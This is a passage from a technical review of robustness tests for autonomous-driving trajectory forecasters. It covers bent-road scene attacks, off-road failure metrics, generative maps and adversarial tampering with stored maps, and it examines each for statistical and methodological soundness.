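They conclude that the limit is needed to keep scenes feasible. But LaneGCN still failed in 85% of these scenes with the limit in place, which may be the more important result, since it means impossible speeds explain few of its failures.

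The comparison also shows a weakness in the control. Without the speed limit, every car in the test was going too fast for the tightest part of its road, yet the lane follower left the road in only 3% of cases. It may have braked before the turn. A car at 14 m/s has about 13.6 m before the tightest point of the illustrated smooth turn, and it can slow to 9.3 m/s in that distance by braking at 4 m/s², which is firm but possible. If the lane follower did this, many of the scenes without the limit were drivable; otherwise, its car model must have allowed cornering that real tyres could not sustain. Either way, its perfect score shows that the geometry of the altered roads is passable, but it is weaker evidence that a real car would have enough grip to follow them.

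### Finding similar roads on real maps

A drivable road can still look unlike any real one, so Bahari and colleagues searched for real roads similar to their altered ones. They searched the four places mentioned earlier using OpenStreetMap, a public map made by volunteers. They used LaneGCN's map-reading network to summarise the layout of each of the 80,000 map squares as a list of 128 numbers, then grouped the squares into 1,000 clusters to speed up the search. For each altered road, they retrieved the ten real squares with the most similar summaries and ran the forecaster on them.

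LaneGCN failed in some squares from each of the four places, but the examples in Bahari and colleagues' supplement include four failures and five successes. The map links for both "New Mexico" examples lead to Mexico City (19.39° N, 99.20° W).

This is useful evidence that the failures are not confined to artificial roads. It is much weaker evidence that the altered roads are typical of real ones, for several reasons:

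- A search for the ten nearest matches always returns ten, even if none of them is close. Bahari and colleagues claim only that the places partially resemble the altered roads.
- The measure of similarity comes from the forecaster under test. Two roads that look alike to LaneGCN's map network might look quite different to a road engineer.
- OpenStreetMap contains no recorded traffic, so the vehicle in each test is hypothetical and there is no recorded path to compare with the prediction.

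A better check would be to measure the curvature of every lane in a city and report how many have a bend as tight as 12.7 m, how suddenly those bends begin and how fast people drive through them. Unlike retrieval, this would show how often a car meets the conditions of the test.

### Where the altered roads are unlike real ones

Calculations based on the formulas for the bends suggest several differences between the altered roads and real ones.

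**Lanes become narrower.** The shift moves both edges of a lane sideways by the same amount, so the gap between them stays at 3.5 m when measured straight across the original road. But the lane now runs at an angle to that road, and its true width is

$$w' = \frac{w}{\sqrt{1+f'^2}}.$$

A 3.5 m lane shrinks to 3.0 m at a slope of 0.6 and to 2.6 m at a slope of 0.9, which the smooth turn reaches at strength 9. A road designer would instead widen the lane in a bend, because the rear wheels of a long vehicle cut the inside of the bend and need extra room.

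Narrower lanes make the off-road test slightly stricter, but the effect is small compared with the errors the test measures. In the earlier example, the car that goes straight at 9.3 m/s ends 28 m ahead, where the centre of the lane has moved 9.7 m to the left. Moving the lane edge 25 cm closer makes little difference to such a forecast, but it could matter for a forecaster that follows the bend and drifts towards the outside.

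**Curvature changes suddenly.** The smooth turn's direction changes continuously, but its curvature drops abruptly from 0.076 per metre to zero where the bend ends. To follow the centreline exactly, the driver of an ordinary car would have to straighten the front wheels instantly from an angle of about 12°. The ripple road has the same problem at its start. On faster roads, engineers avoid such jumps by joining a straight and a bend with a stretch of gradually changing curvature.

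A driver can handle a sudden jump in curvature by starting to turn the wheel slightly early. At the speed limit for the bend, a driver who takes time $t$ to turn the wheel strays from the centreline by at most about $\mu g t^2/24$. This is 7 cm for half a second and 29 cm for a full second. Both fit within a 3.0 m lane, so a driver can still follow the road even though the jumps are unrealistic.

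Other roads in the scene change oddly. A side street at right angles to the vehicle's road slides sideways without bending. If it crosses the vehicle's road where the added bend has a slope of 0.6, the junction angle changes from 90° to 59°. Adding a bend to the left may make a road that already curves to the right straighter. Some altered scenes are therefore easier than the originals, although the search will discard those if another bend causes more off-road points.

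Drivers usually slow down before a sharp bend, so a real recording of the same road would often show the car braking, which could help a forecaster. The altered history keeps the pattern of the original drive, so a car that was moving at a steady speed is still moving at a steady, though lower, speed 5 m before the bend. The test is harder than real driving in this respect.

Hallgarten and colleagues measure displacement error against a pseudo-ground truth, which is the original driver's recorded path bent to fit the altered road and slowed down if necessary. They acknowledge that this adds uncertainty to the error. The bent path copies the original driver's position in the lane, but a person on the new road might cut the corner or brake.

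Bending the future path can also distort its timing. Shifting a point sideways doesn't change its distance ahead, so on a slope of 0.6 the car covers 1.17 m of road for every metre forward, and a recorded speed of 9.3 m/s becomes 10.9 m/s. At the tightest part of the illustrated bend, the car would be moving at 10.2 m/s and would need 0.84 $g$ of sideways grip, above the limit of 0.7 $g$. A tester who bends the future path must correct its speed afterwards.

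Without that correction, the bent path ends about 2.5 m further along the road than a car holding a constant 9.3 m/s would. This exceeds Argoverse's 2.0 m miss threshold, so a forecast that followed the bend perfectly at constant speed could still be scored as a miss. Off-road rates mostly avoid this problem because they compare the prediction with the road, but they depend on the pseudo-ground truth if the tester uses it to choose which of several predicted paths to score.

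Bahari and colleagues acknowledge that their three bend functions leave out many real situations. The functions add no junctions, roundabouts or slip roads. The team also tested merging lanes, as an example of how others could extend the method, and got an HOR of 14%.

### Maps made by generative models

A generative map model learns from real maps to produce new ones, and could supply the junctions and merges that the three bends lack. Bahari and colleagues rejected this approach in 2021 because generated maps can contain artifacts and because a model trained on one set of roads may only produce more roads of the same kind. A forecaster that does well on familiar roads would probably do well on those too. The first objection was fair for the models of the time but applies less to newer ones.

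*RoadWeaver* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how well several generators connect their roads. Two of these, MetaDrive and RoadGen, assemble maps from preset pieces according to rules. HDMapGen (2021) is a learned model that produces lanes directly. RoadWeaver combines the two approaches, using a learned model to draw a rough layout of main roads and then hand-written procedures to add side streets and lanes.

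| Generator | Pairs of points with a valid route between them | Points that lie on a loop | Average gap between lane ends that should meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive (rules) | 99.3% | 50.5% | 8.17 m |
| RoadGen (rules) | 100.0% | 0.0% | 4.80 m |
| HDMapGen (learned) | 56.2% | 46.5% | 4.32 m |
| RoadWeaver (both) | 99.8% | 85.2% | 0.24 m |

A gap of 4.32 m is wider than a lane, so if a forecaster left the road there, the map would be at fault. RoadWeaver's average gap of 0.24 m is far less serious, but a bent recording has no such gaps, because the sideways shift keeps connected lanes connected. The measures check only that the roads join up and don't compare their shapes with those of roads in real towns. Li and colleagues list greater realism as future work.

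RoadWeaver learned its layouts from about 58,000 pieces of road network in 144 cities, a far wider range than any of the forecasting datasets covers. It takes 1.4 to 3.5 s to produce a map. When Li and colleagues loaded 100 of its maps into a driving simulator, the route planner found a valid path in 98.7% of 1,000 attempts.

*ControlMap* (Farag, Wäldele and Yao, 2026) gives the tester more control over the layout. Its model takes a simple road outline from OpenStreetMap and fills in the lanes by diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a map appears. The model was trained on Las Vegas, Pittsburgh and Singapore, and in tests it also followed outlines from Boston, which it had never seen. This partly answers the objection that learned models cannot go beyond their training data, although the new road shapes come from the outline and the model adds only the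 detail.

The gain in realism is uneven. Farag and colleagues compared their model with SLEDGE, the generator it builds on, which receives no outline. They used Fréchet distances, which measure how much a property differs between generated and real maps, so lower is better. With the outline, the distance for how far a car can travel through the network fell from 0.56 to 0.17, but the distance for local connectivity rose from 0.02 to 0.55 because the outlines leave out small connecting lanes and the model doesn't restore them. Plausibility, roughly the share of generated maps that fall close to real ones, rose from 28% to 44%.

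Missing connectors in a generated map could cause a test to penalize forecasters for reasonable predictions. For example, if the map leaves out a slip road that the real junction has, a forecaster that has learned how such junctions work might predict a car there, and the test would count the prediction as off-road. Farag and colleagues say they have not yet validated their maps for use with planners.

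*Scenario Dreamer* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2025) generates the traffic along with the lanes. Its diffusion model works directly on lists of lane points and vehicles, and predicts which lanes connect. Each scene covers a 64 m square around the car, and the model can extend it by generating further pieces. The tester can set the number of lanes and vehicles, but not how sharply the road bends. To get a bend with a radius of 13 m, the tester would have to generate many scenes and pick out the suitable ones.

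Rowe and colleagues found that planners trained by reinforcement learning had more difficulty in these scenes than in ones replayed from recordings. This suggests the scenes could be useful as hard tests, but it doesn't show whether a forecaster would fail on them, or whether the difficulty comes from the roads or the traffic. In their system, a separate learned model decides how the vehicles move. If a tester used those movements as the right answers, the test would partly measure whether the forecaster agrees with that model.

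Generated maps also lack the before-and-after comparison that makes a bent recording easy to interpret. When a forecaster stays on the road in the original scene and leaves it after the tester adds a bend, the bend and any slowing of the car are the only things that changed. On a newly generated map, the junctions, lane widths, traffic and road shape may all be unfamiliar. A tester can recover some of this control by applying the three bends to generated maps and comparing the forecasts on each map before and after. The lane follower and the speed limit would also work there, and running the lane follower first would reveal many of the maps whose lanes do not join.

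## Scoring the forecaster and comparing published failure rates

Researchers have scored at least seven neural forecasters on the three bends since 2021. All seven predicted paths that left the road far more often on the altered roads than on the original ones. The table lists their scores before any repair, oldest first.

| Test | Forecaster | Dataset | Measure | Original roads | Altered roads | Bends and predictions scored |
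|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bahari and colleagues, 2021 | DATF | Argoverse 1 | HOR | 2% | 82% | Worst bend found by search; mode nearest the true path |
| | WIMP | Argoverse 1 | HOR | 1% | 63% | Same |
| | LaneGCN | Argoverse 1 | HOR | 1% | 66% | Worst bend found by search; most probable mode |
| Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023 | LaneGCN | Argoverse 1 | ORP | 0.7% | 63.9% | Double turn, worse of left and right; all modes, weighted by probability |
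| | MultiPath++ | Argoverse 1 | ORP | 1.7% | 67.1% | Same |
| Rahimi and Alahi, 2024 | Autobots | Argoverse 2 | Off-road distance | 0.30 | 1.19 | Average over bend types and strengths; all modes equally |
| | Autobots | nuScenes | Off-road distance | 1.93 | 4.69 | Same |
| | Wayformer | Argoverse 2 | Off-road distance | 0.68 | 4.16 | Same |
| | Wayformer | nuScenes | Off-road distance | 2.73 | 8.89 | Same |
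| Abouelazm and colleagues, 2025 | HPTR | Argoverse 2 | HOR | 1.5% | 66.0% | Worst of 54 bends; apparently all six modes equally |

DATF has the highest rate in the first test, although its developers trained it with a loss that encourages on-road predictions. HPTR is the attention network Abouelazm and colleagues used as their baseline. All seven designs predate 2025, so the table gives little information about the newest forecasters.

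LaneGCN and HPTR both score 66%, but this is a coincidence. For LaneGCN, it is the share of scenes in which the most probable 3 s path left the road. For HPTR, it is apparently the share of all predicted 6 s paths that did. The rates for each type of bend are easier to compare:

| Forecaster and measure | Original | Smooth turn | Double turn | Ripple road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DATF, HOR | 2% | 77% | 76% | 80% |
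| WIMP, HOR | 1% | 46% | 50% | 58% |
| LaneGCN, HOR | 1% | 40% | 60% | 62% |
| LaneGCN, ORP | 0.7% | 38.2% | 63.9% | 61.2% |
| MultiPath++, ORP | 1.7% | 65.5% | 67.1% | 72.9% |
| HPTR, HOR | 1.5% | 29.5% | 51.5% | 61.0% |

Two research groups tested LaneGCN, one scoring a single mode and the other scoring all of them, and their results are within four points of each other on every bend. This suggests that the failures don't depend on one group's code and that LaneGCN's modes tend to leave the road together. If they left it separately, the two scores would probably differ more.

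### One forecast with several failure rates

An off-road rate depends on which predicted paths the tester counts and how they are weighted. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.5 to a path that follows the bend and 0.1 to each of five paths that leave the road. The off-road rate is 50% if the tester weights the paths by probability, as ORP does, but 83% if all six count equally.

ORP is the HOR a tester would get on average by drawing one path per scene at random according to the forecaster's own probabilities. Counting all paths equally gives the same result as ORP with equal probabilities.

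The HPTR test seems to count all paths equally. Abouelazm and colleagues describe their 66% as a share of trajectories, and their other rates fit this reading. At six paths for each of their 100 scenes, HORs of 1.5%, 29.5% and 51.5% correspond to 9, 177 and 309 of 600 paths. These rates would be impossible with one path per scene, because 100 paths can only give whole percentages.

The choice of path also affects comparisons within the first test. WIMP's 63% failure rate looks slightly better than LaneGCN's 66%, but WIMP was scored more leniently, so the two rates don't show which forecaster is more robust. DATF was scored as leniently as WIMP and still failed far more often.

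### Worst cases and averages

Given LaneGCN's worst-case HOR of 66%, its failure rate over all 60 bends could be anywhere from 1.1%, if only one bend per failing scene caused a failure, to 66%, if every bend did.

HPTR's overall rate is also a worst case. It is higher than the rate for any single type of bend, so it can't be an average. Rahimi and Alahi instead average over bend types and strengths, so mild bends lower their scores.

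Strength has a large effect. Bahari and colleagues report the following HORs for LaneGCN as they raise the strength of the bends:

| Strength | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HOR | 8% | 35% | 49% | 58% | 66% |

These five rates average 43%, even though the tester still searches for the worst bend at each strength. Reporting only the 66% leaves out how quickly the failures begin.

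Dropping easy scenes raises the failure rates. Bahari and colleagues repeated their test without scenes in which failure is nearly impossible, such as those with a stationary car. The hard off-road rate (HOR) rose to 81% for LaneGCN, 82% for WIMP and 99% for DATF. These figures better describe moving cars, but the rates did not all rise by the same factor, as they would have if the dropped scenes had contained no failures. On smooth turns, LaneGCN's soft off-road rate (SOR) nearly tripled, from 8% to 23%, while DATF's rose only from 37% to 44%. Either DATF often failed in the dropped scenes, or something else in the test also changed.

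Published HOR on altered roads ranges from 8 to 81% for the same forecaster, LaneGCN, depending on the strength of the bends and the scenes included.

### Scores that measure distance

Rahimi and Alahi's off-road scores are not percentages. Let $\phi(z)$ be the distance from a predicted point $z$ to the edge of the drivable area, counted as negative inside the area, and let $c$ be a safety margin. For $K$ modes of $T$ points each, their score is

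$$D = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max\big(\phi(z_t^k)+c,\;0\big).$$

The formula adds up distances over all points in a path, then averages over the modes. Unlike HOR, the score rises as a point moves further from the road. But points on the road also add to the score if they are within the margin, so the score can be above zero even if no path leaves the road.

Wayformer's published average score of 4.16 on Argoverse 2 can't be converted into an off-road rate, because very different forecasts can produce the same score. Ignoring the margin, a scene scores about 4.2 if one of six modes has ten points 2.5 m outside the road and the other five modes stay on it. It also scores about 4.2 if all six modes have four points just over 1 m outside. If the six modes are equally probable, ORP is 17% in the first case and 100% in the second.

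The sum also grows with the number of predicted points, so a longer or more finely sampled forecast can score worse even if it goes no further off the road. Scores from different datasets are comparable only if the horizon and sampling rate are the same. Rahimi and Alahi used 2 s of history and 6 s of future on both datasets, although the standard history on Argoverse 2 is 5 s.

Comparisons within their test are more reliable, and they show that a forecaster with better benchmark accuracy can stray further off altered roads. Wayformer had a lower minADE than Autobots on the original Argoverse 2 roads (0.87 m against 0.92 m), but its off-road score on the altered roads was 3.5 times as high.

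### Comparison with a forecaster that reads no map

A failure rate is easier to interpret when compared with that of a simple rule on the same scenes. Hallgarten and colleagues tested a rule that ignores the map and extends the car's motion at six fixed accelerations. On original roads, the rule's ORP was 14.5%, far worse than the neural networks' 0.7% and 1.7%, but on double turns its 57.6% was better than LaneGCN's 63.9% and MultiPath++'s 67.1%.

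Part of the rule's advantage comes from braking. A car travelling at 9.3 m/s that brakes at 4 m/s² stops after 10.8 m, before the illustrated bend shifts the lane away from its path, so it stays on the road without following the bend. The rule's displacement errors were also much larger than the networks'. Still, both networks had the map, and neither had a lower off-road probability on this bend than the rule, which had no map. LaneGCN did better than the rule on smooth turns, at 38.2% against 58.2%.

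Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *ControlledShifts*, argue for such a reference in all robustness tests, because a forecaster that is already inaccurate can lose little accuracy when conditions change. They re-split the Waymo Open Motion Dataset so that the test scenes differ from the training scenes in a chosen way. In one split, they trained forecasters on scenes with fewer irrelevant vehicles, then tested them on the scenes with the most, after removing those vehicles. The minFDE of a naive forecaster, which had no map and no information about other traffic, rose by 12%, from 11.4 to 12.8 m. Wayformer's rose by 21%, from 2.4 to 2.9 m. Judged by percentage change alone, the naive forecaster would be more robust, even though its error was over four times Wayformer's.

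Their remedy is a quality score. For each error measure, they divide the naive forecaster's error by the tested forecaster's error, once on familiar scenes and once on shifted ones. They take the geometric mean of the two ratios, then average the results across the measures. A score above 1 means the tested forecaster is better overall than the naive one.

This score can hide the failures that a scene attack reveals. For LaneGCN on double turns, with the fixed-acceleration rule as the reference and ORP as the error, the calculation is

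$$\sqrt{\frac{14.5}{0.7}\times\frac{57.6}{63.9}} \approx 4.3.$$

LaneGCN looks more than four times as good as the rule because its ORP on ordinary roads is very low, even though it is worse on the altered roads. The two ratios, about 21 and 0.9, are more informative when reported separately.

Re-split recordings have an advantage over bent ones because the recorded driver actually drove on the road in the test. But they contain only roads that someone recorded, so they can complement the added bends but not replace them. Navarro and colleagues also hold out unusual road layouts, such as a fast, straight road with few crossings.

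### The error of a 100-scene test

Abouelazm and colleagues altered 100 scenes. If a forecaster fails in a share $p$ of $n$ independently chosen scenes, the 95% margin of error is approximately

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.66\times 0.34}{100}} \approx 0.093.$$

HPTR's measured failure rate of 66% on altered roads has a margin of about 9 points either way, so the rate over all comparable scenes could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 75%. That is precise enough to show that HPTR fails far more often on altered roads than on original ones, where its rate was 1.5%, but not to rank it against a forecaster with a rate of 60%.

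Counting six paths per scene makes the sample look larger than it is, because all six come from the same road and history and tend to fail together. The margin of error would be under 4 points for 600 independent paths. If the correlation between failures in the same scene were 0.5, the 600 paths would be equivalent to about 171 independent ones, and the margin would be 7 points. Trying 54 bends on each scene makes the search more thorough but doesn't add any scenes.

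Larger tests are feasible. At this failure rate, a margin of error of 2 percentage points requires about 2,200 scenes. Hallgarten and colleagues used the Argoverse 1 test set, which has 39,472 scenes, enough for a margin of half a point.

Testing two forecasters on the same scenes also makes the comparison more precise, because scenes where both fail or both succeed don't affect the difference. Suppose one forecaster fails in 66 of 100 scenes and another in 58. If they were tested on separate sets of scenes, the 8-point difference has a margin of error of about 13 points. If they were tested on the same set, and only the first fails in 14 scenes and only the second in 6, the margin falls to about 9 points. That is still larger than the difference, which could therefore be due to chance.

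Low rates need similar care. If a forecaster has no failures in 100 independent scenes, its true rate could still be about 3%.

None of these margins account for differences between training runs. Two copies of a network trained from different random starting weights may fail on different roads, and testing one copy cannot measure that variation.

### Trying one forecaster's failures on another

Bahari and colleagues saved the altered roads on which each forecaster failed, then ran the other two forecasters on them.

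| Roads found for | Forecaster tested on them | SOR | HOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaneGCN | WIMP | 20% | 61% |
| LaneGCN | DATF | 37% | 82% |
| WIMP | LaneGCN | 20% | 63% |
| WIMP | DATF | 40% | 82% |
| DATF | LaneGCN | 11% | 44% |
| DATF | WIMP | 13% | 46% |

The table leaves out each forecaster's score on its own roads, where HOR is 100% because the test keeps only roads on which that forecaster failed. Roads found for LaneGCN and WIMP, the two stronger forecasters, also made the other forecasters fail in 61 to 82% of cases, with SORs of 20 to 40%. Roads found for DATF transferred less well, probably because DATF fails on many roads that the stronger forecasters can follow.

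LaneGCN failed on 44% of the roads found by searching for DATF's failures. That search did not use LaneGCN's predictions, so LaneGCN's failures can't all depend on a few bends tailored to it. A tester could find difficult roads with one open-source forecaster and use them on another whose predictions take a lot of compute.

The transfer rates are somewhat inflated, though, because keeping only scenes in which some forecaster failed removes most parked and slow cars, which rarely cause off-road predictions. DATF's 82% on LaneGCN's roads equals its HOR over all scenes in its own search, but its HOR in that search was 99% with the trivial scenes removed. A control using random bends of the same strength on the same scenes would show how much of the transfer is due to the search and how much to sharp bends being hard in general.

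### Failures that stay on the road

Off-road rates miss many forecasts that cross into oncoming traffic. On a two-way road with one 3.5 m lane in each direction and traffic driving on the right, a car approaches the illustrated smooth turn at 9.3 m/s, and the forecaster predicts that it will continue straight. If the road bends left, the predicted path leaves the road on the right, and 15 of the 30 predicted points are off-road. If the road bends right, the path first crosses the oncoming lane, which is part of the drivable area, so only 9 points are off-road. If the road instead has two lanes in each direction and the car is in the outer one, no points are off-road on the right bend.

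Bahari and colleagues found more off-road predictions on left bends than on right bends and suggested dataset bias as a possible reason. The position of the oncoming lanes could produce the same pattern, even if the forecaster were equally inaccurate on both.

A measure of direction would catch many of these wrong-way forecasts. Rahimi and Alahi define one that compares each predicted point's position and heading with nearby lane centrelines and penalises the mismatch with the best-fitting centreline. They report this measure for original roads, but only the off-road score for altered roads. Such a measure could also be extended to sudden lane changes, which stay within the drivable area and may follow the right direction of travel.

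Collisions also need a separate count. When Bahari and colleagues searched for road bends that made the predicted path hit another vehicle, the collision rate rose from 0.55% on original roads to 1.68% on altered ones, still far below the off-road rates. A wrong path counts as a collision in this test only if another recorded vehicle is in the way, so a low collision rate does not mean the predicted paths are safe to plan around.

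A forecast can stay on the road and still be wrong about where the car will go. Hallgarten and colleagues count a miss when the most probable path ends more than 2 m from the pseudo-ground truth. After they repaired LaneGCN and MultiPath++ with a Frenet frame, ORP fell below 4% on all three bends, but the miss rate was still 70 to 88%. Some of these misses may come from the bent path's distorted timing, and the repaired forecasters also missed in 54 to 60% of original scenes. The remaining gap is large enough that a low off-road rate doesn't establish that a forecast is accurate.

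A model can achieve a low off-road rate by predicting that vehicles hardly move. *Path Diffuser* tests models that generate traffic from a map and starting positions, without any motion history. It counts a vehicle as off-road if it strays more than 4 m from a lane centreline. By this definition, even the recorded traffic has an off-road rate of 5.49%. On altered roads, a plain diffusion model had the lowest rate, 4.98%, but most of its vehicles barely moved from where they started, and their final error averaged 23.33 m.

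A forecaster should ultimately be judged by whether its bad forecasts lead to bad driving. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) found a mismatch between conventional prediction errors and forecasters' effect on planning. Its alternative metric weighs accuracy against the diversity of the predicted paths according to how critical the situation is, and it correlated more strongly with driving performance. A similar test for altered roads would feed the failed forecasts to a planner and count the dangerous manoeuvres that result.

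### Details needed to judge a result

A reader needs the following details to interpret a published failure rate or compare it with another:

- the dataset, the number of scenes, and the rule for dropping any of them, especially scenes with slow or stationary cars;
- the types, strengths and directions of the bends, the number tried per scene, and whether the score is a worst case or an average;
- any speed limit applied to the car, and the results of a lane follower on the same roads;
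- the lengths of the history and forecast, and the time between predicted points;
- the number of modes, how the tester chose or weighted them, and what served as the true path if that choice depended on it;
- the exact formula for the off-road measure, including its units, any margin, and the definition of the drivable area;
- separate scores on original and altered roads, with those of a forecaster that reads no map;
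- a margin of error that treats scenes, rather than individual paths or bends, as the independent samples;
- displacement error, wrong-way driving and collisions on the altered roads;
- the altered scenes themselves, or the code and settings that reproduce them, so that others can test a new forecaster on the same roads.

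## Testing a forecaster against a tampered stored map

Zheng and colleagues (2023) tested an attack in which an intruder on the map server adds small errors to the map. Earlier attacks on forecasters altered the motion history of a nearby vehicle, which in practice may mean driving that vehicle strangely in traffic. Editing the map doesn't expose the intruder to the danger of driving that way.

Zheng and colleagues compared an intruder who has all the forecaster's parameters (full access) with one who can only query it (query access).

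The four target forecasters date from 2020 to 2022. Trajectron++ and AgentFormer take a raster map, a stack of 100 × 100 pixel images with one image for each kind of map feature. LaPred and PGP take a vector map. LaPred receives each lane as a sequence of evenly spaced points, while PGP receives a graph of short centreline pieces, each with a position, a direction and markers for stop lines and crosswalks.

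### Searching for a harmful error

If $\delta$ is the error added to the map, the search tries to maximise

$$L(\delta) = \mathrm{minADE}\big(g(h, S+\delta, a),\, y\big) + \mathrm{minFDE}\big(g(h, S+\delta, a),\, y\big),$$

where $y$ is the vehicle's recorded future. Both measures take the best of ten predicted trajectories, so the search has to spoil every good trajectory and not just the most probable one.

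Limits on $\delta$ are meant to keep the tampering hard to notice:

- On a raster map, each pixel can change by up to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a separate version of the attack, up to 50 pixels can flip between 0 and 1, which is 0.5% of the pixels in one layer.
- On a vector map, each lane point can move by up to 1 m along each axis, or 1.41 m diagonally.

With full access, the intruder can use gradient ascent. The calculation that trains a network can also give the slope of $L$ for every number in the map, which shows whether raising that number would make the forecast worse or better. The attack moves each number by a tenth of its limit in the harmful direction, cuts back any that exceed the limit, and then recalculates the slopes:

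$$\delta_{k+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{[-\epsilon,\,\epsilon]}\Big(\delta_k + \frac{\epsilon}{10}\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta L(\delta_k)\big)\Big).$$

$\epsilon$ is the limit. For lane points, each step is 10 cm along each axis. A point can reach its limit in ten steps, but the search runs for 100 so that it can reverse a shift that stops being harmful as other points move. At each step, the pixel-flipping version changes the five pixels with the steepest slopes.

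For an intruder who can only query the forecaster and so cannot calculate gradients, Zheng and colleagues used particle swarm optimisation. Each particle is one complete candidate error. The search runs the forecaster on every candidate and records $L$. It then moves each particle partly in its previous direction, partly towards the best candidate on its path so far, and partly towards the best candidate in the whole swarm so far.

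On vector maps, the search used 100 particles for 100 rounds, so tampering with the map for a single prediction took about 10,000 forecasts. A raster map has too many pixels to search one by one, so each particle described two rectangular patches by position, size and rotation, and the search flipped the pixels inside them. The raster search used 50 particles for 30 rounds.

### Errors before and after tampering

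The main test covered the whole nuScenes validation set, with 9,040 road users to forecast. The table gives ADE in metres, with FDE in brackets.

| Forecaster | Correct map | Full access, small shifts | Full access, pixel flips | Query access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | 2.37 (5.36) | 4.43 (11.11) | 3.45 (8.51) | 2.71 (6.67) |
| AgentFormer | 1.45 (2.86) | 2.59 (6.10) | 2.31 (5.26) | 1.70 (3.73) |
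| PGP | 0.94 (1.55) | 1.61 (3.58) | – | 1.26 (2.92) |
| LaPred | 1.22 (2.24) | 1.73 (3.91) | – | 1.41 (2.93) |

When the attacker had full access to the forecaster, small shifts in pixel values or lane points raised ADE by 42% for LaPred and by 71 to 87% for the other three forecasters. When the attacker could only query the forecaster, the increases were 14 to 34%, though a longer search might have narrowed the gap. The percentages don't show whether raster or vector maps are safer, because a 0.03 limit on pixel changes can't be converted into a limit in metres on lane-point shifts.

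On vector maps, tampering could move a lane point by at most 1.41 m, but it raised minFDE by an average of 2.03 m for PGP and 1.67 m for LaPred. Increases that large are possible only if some predicted end points moved by more than 1.41 m, so these forecasters were not just following a slightly misplaced lane. In one example, PGP predicted a lane change for a car that stayed in its lane.

The study has no control with random errors of the same size, so it's unclear how much of the damage required a search and how much any random 1 m error would have caused. Because it also reports no off-road rates, its results can't be compared with those of the scene attack.

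In *Hacking Predictors Means Hacking Cars*, Gibson, Babazadeh and colleagues (2024) independently found that small map changes make Trajectron++ and AgentFormer less accurate. Changes of 0.01 per pixel raised ADE by a median of 17.8% for Trajectron++ and 17.3% for AgentFormer, and changes of 0.1 raised it by 162% and 112%. They trained both forecasters on a small sample of nuScenes and included training scenes in the analysis, so these figures are only roughly comparable with the ones above.

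Gibson and colleagues also compared map errors with errors in the motion history, altering each input by half its normal range. The history errors did hundreds of times more damage, but they shifted positions by 40 m, including the current position, from which Trajectron++ starts its predicted path. When the researchers left the current position unaltered, the median increase in Trajectron++'s error was about the same for map errors (85.5%) as for history errors (83.4%).

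In another demonstration, a tampered map led a simple planner to stop a car abruptly from 17.6 m/s. This shows that a bad forecast can stop a car, but the attack changed each pixel by 20 times its full range, so the result doesn't show that a hidden map error can do the same.

Removing the map would make attacks on the motion history more effective. In *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), Trajectron++ had a 31% lower ADE under these attacks with a map than without one.

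### Removing LaPred's first convolution layer

Small shifts affected LaPred the least. Its map encoder begins with a one-dimensional convolution, which combines each lane point with its neighbours along the lane. Zheng and colleagues suspected that this layer was weakening the attack, so they retrained LaPred without it and compared the two versions on ten scenes.

| LaPred | ADE, correct map | ADE, tampered map | Increase |
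|---|---|---|---|
| With the convolution | 1.10 m | 1.71 m | 55% |
| Without it | 1.20 m | 2.49 m | 108% |

If the convolution averages neighbouring lane points, that would explain the difference. When an attack shifts alternate points 1 m left and 1 m right, a plain average over three successive points reduces each shift to a third of a metre. But LaPred learns the convolution's weights, so the layer may not act as an average, and the study didn't examine the learned weights. The test was also small, with ten scenes and one retrained copy, although a doubling of the effect is hard to attribute to chance alone.

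### Filtering the map before the forecast

Zheng and colleagues then tested a filter for each form of map on the same ten scenes. For raster maps, they used two morphological operations, opening and closing, with a 3 × 3 pixel square. Opening removes bright specks too small to contain the square, and closing fills dark gaps too small to contain it. Most real map features are larger than the square, so they pass through almost unchanged. For vector maps, they smoothed the points along each lane.

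| Forecaster | Correct map | Tampered map | Tampered map with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | 1.31 (2.64) | 2.05 (5.02) | 1.32 (2.75) |
| AgentFormer | 2.21 (5.13) | 3.72 (9.31) | 2.23 (5.27) |
| PGP | 0.80 (1.23) | 1.35 (3.05) | 1.12 (2.36) |
| LaPred | 1.10 (2.04) | 1.71 (3.93) | 1.01 (3.28) |

The raster filter brought the errors to within 5% of those on the correct map. Smoothing was less effective. Zheng and colleagues say it reduced the impact by 25%, which matches the average fall in ADE and FDE for PGP and LaPred.

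Some of these numbers look doubtful. With the filter, LaPred's ADE of 1.01 m is lower than on the correct map, but its FDE is still 61% higher. Without that ADE, the average fall is 19%. Of the two raster forecasters, Trajectron++ has the lower error here but the higher error on the full validation set, so their labels may have been swapped.

The larger problem is that the attacks took no account of the filters. An intruder who knew about them could search for errors that pass through:

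- A bright block of 3 × 3 pixels survives opening, and the limit of 50 flipped pixels allows five such blocks. The intruder could also push a straight edge of the drivable area outwards by one pixel over a length of 50 pixels, and the filter would leave the new edge in place.
- Smoothing along a lane has almost no effect on an error that changes slowly along it, such as a 1 m shift of the whole lane to the left.

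Finding these errors would take little extra work. Smoothing is a weighted average, so gradient ascent can treat it as one more layer of the network. An intruder with query access would run the same search on the forecaster with its filter attached. Zheng and colleagues say the raster filter also removes the patches found with query access, but their published figures cover only the 0.03 pixel changes. A patch larger than the filter's square should survive.

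Filters meant to protect image classifiers have often failed against attackers who know how they work. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes ways to get around several filters, including image compression and random cropping. If a filter had no usable slope, the attack left it out when calculating slopes but still applied it when running the network. If a filter was random, the attack averaged over many random draws. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues defeated thirteen published defences by tailoring an attack to each. In *DRIFT* (2025), attacks designed for older filters reduced the protected classifiers' accuracy to almost zero.

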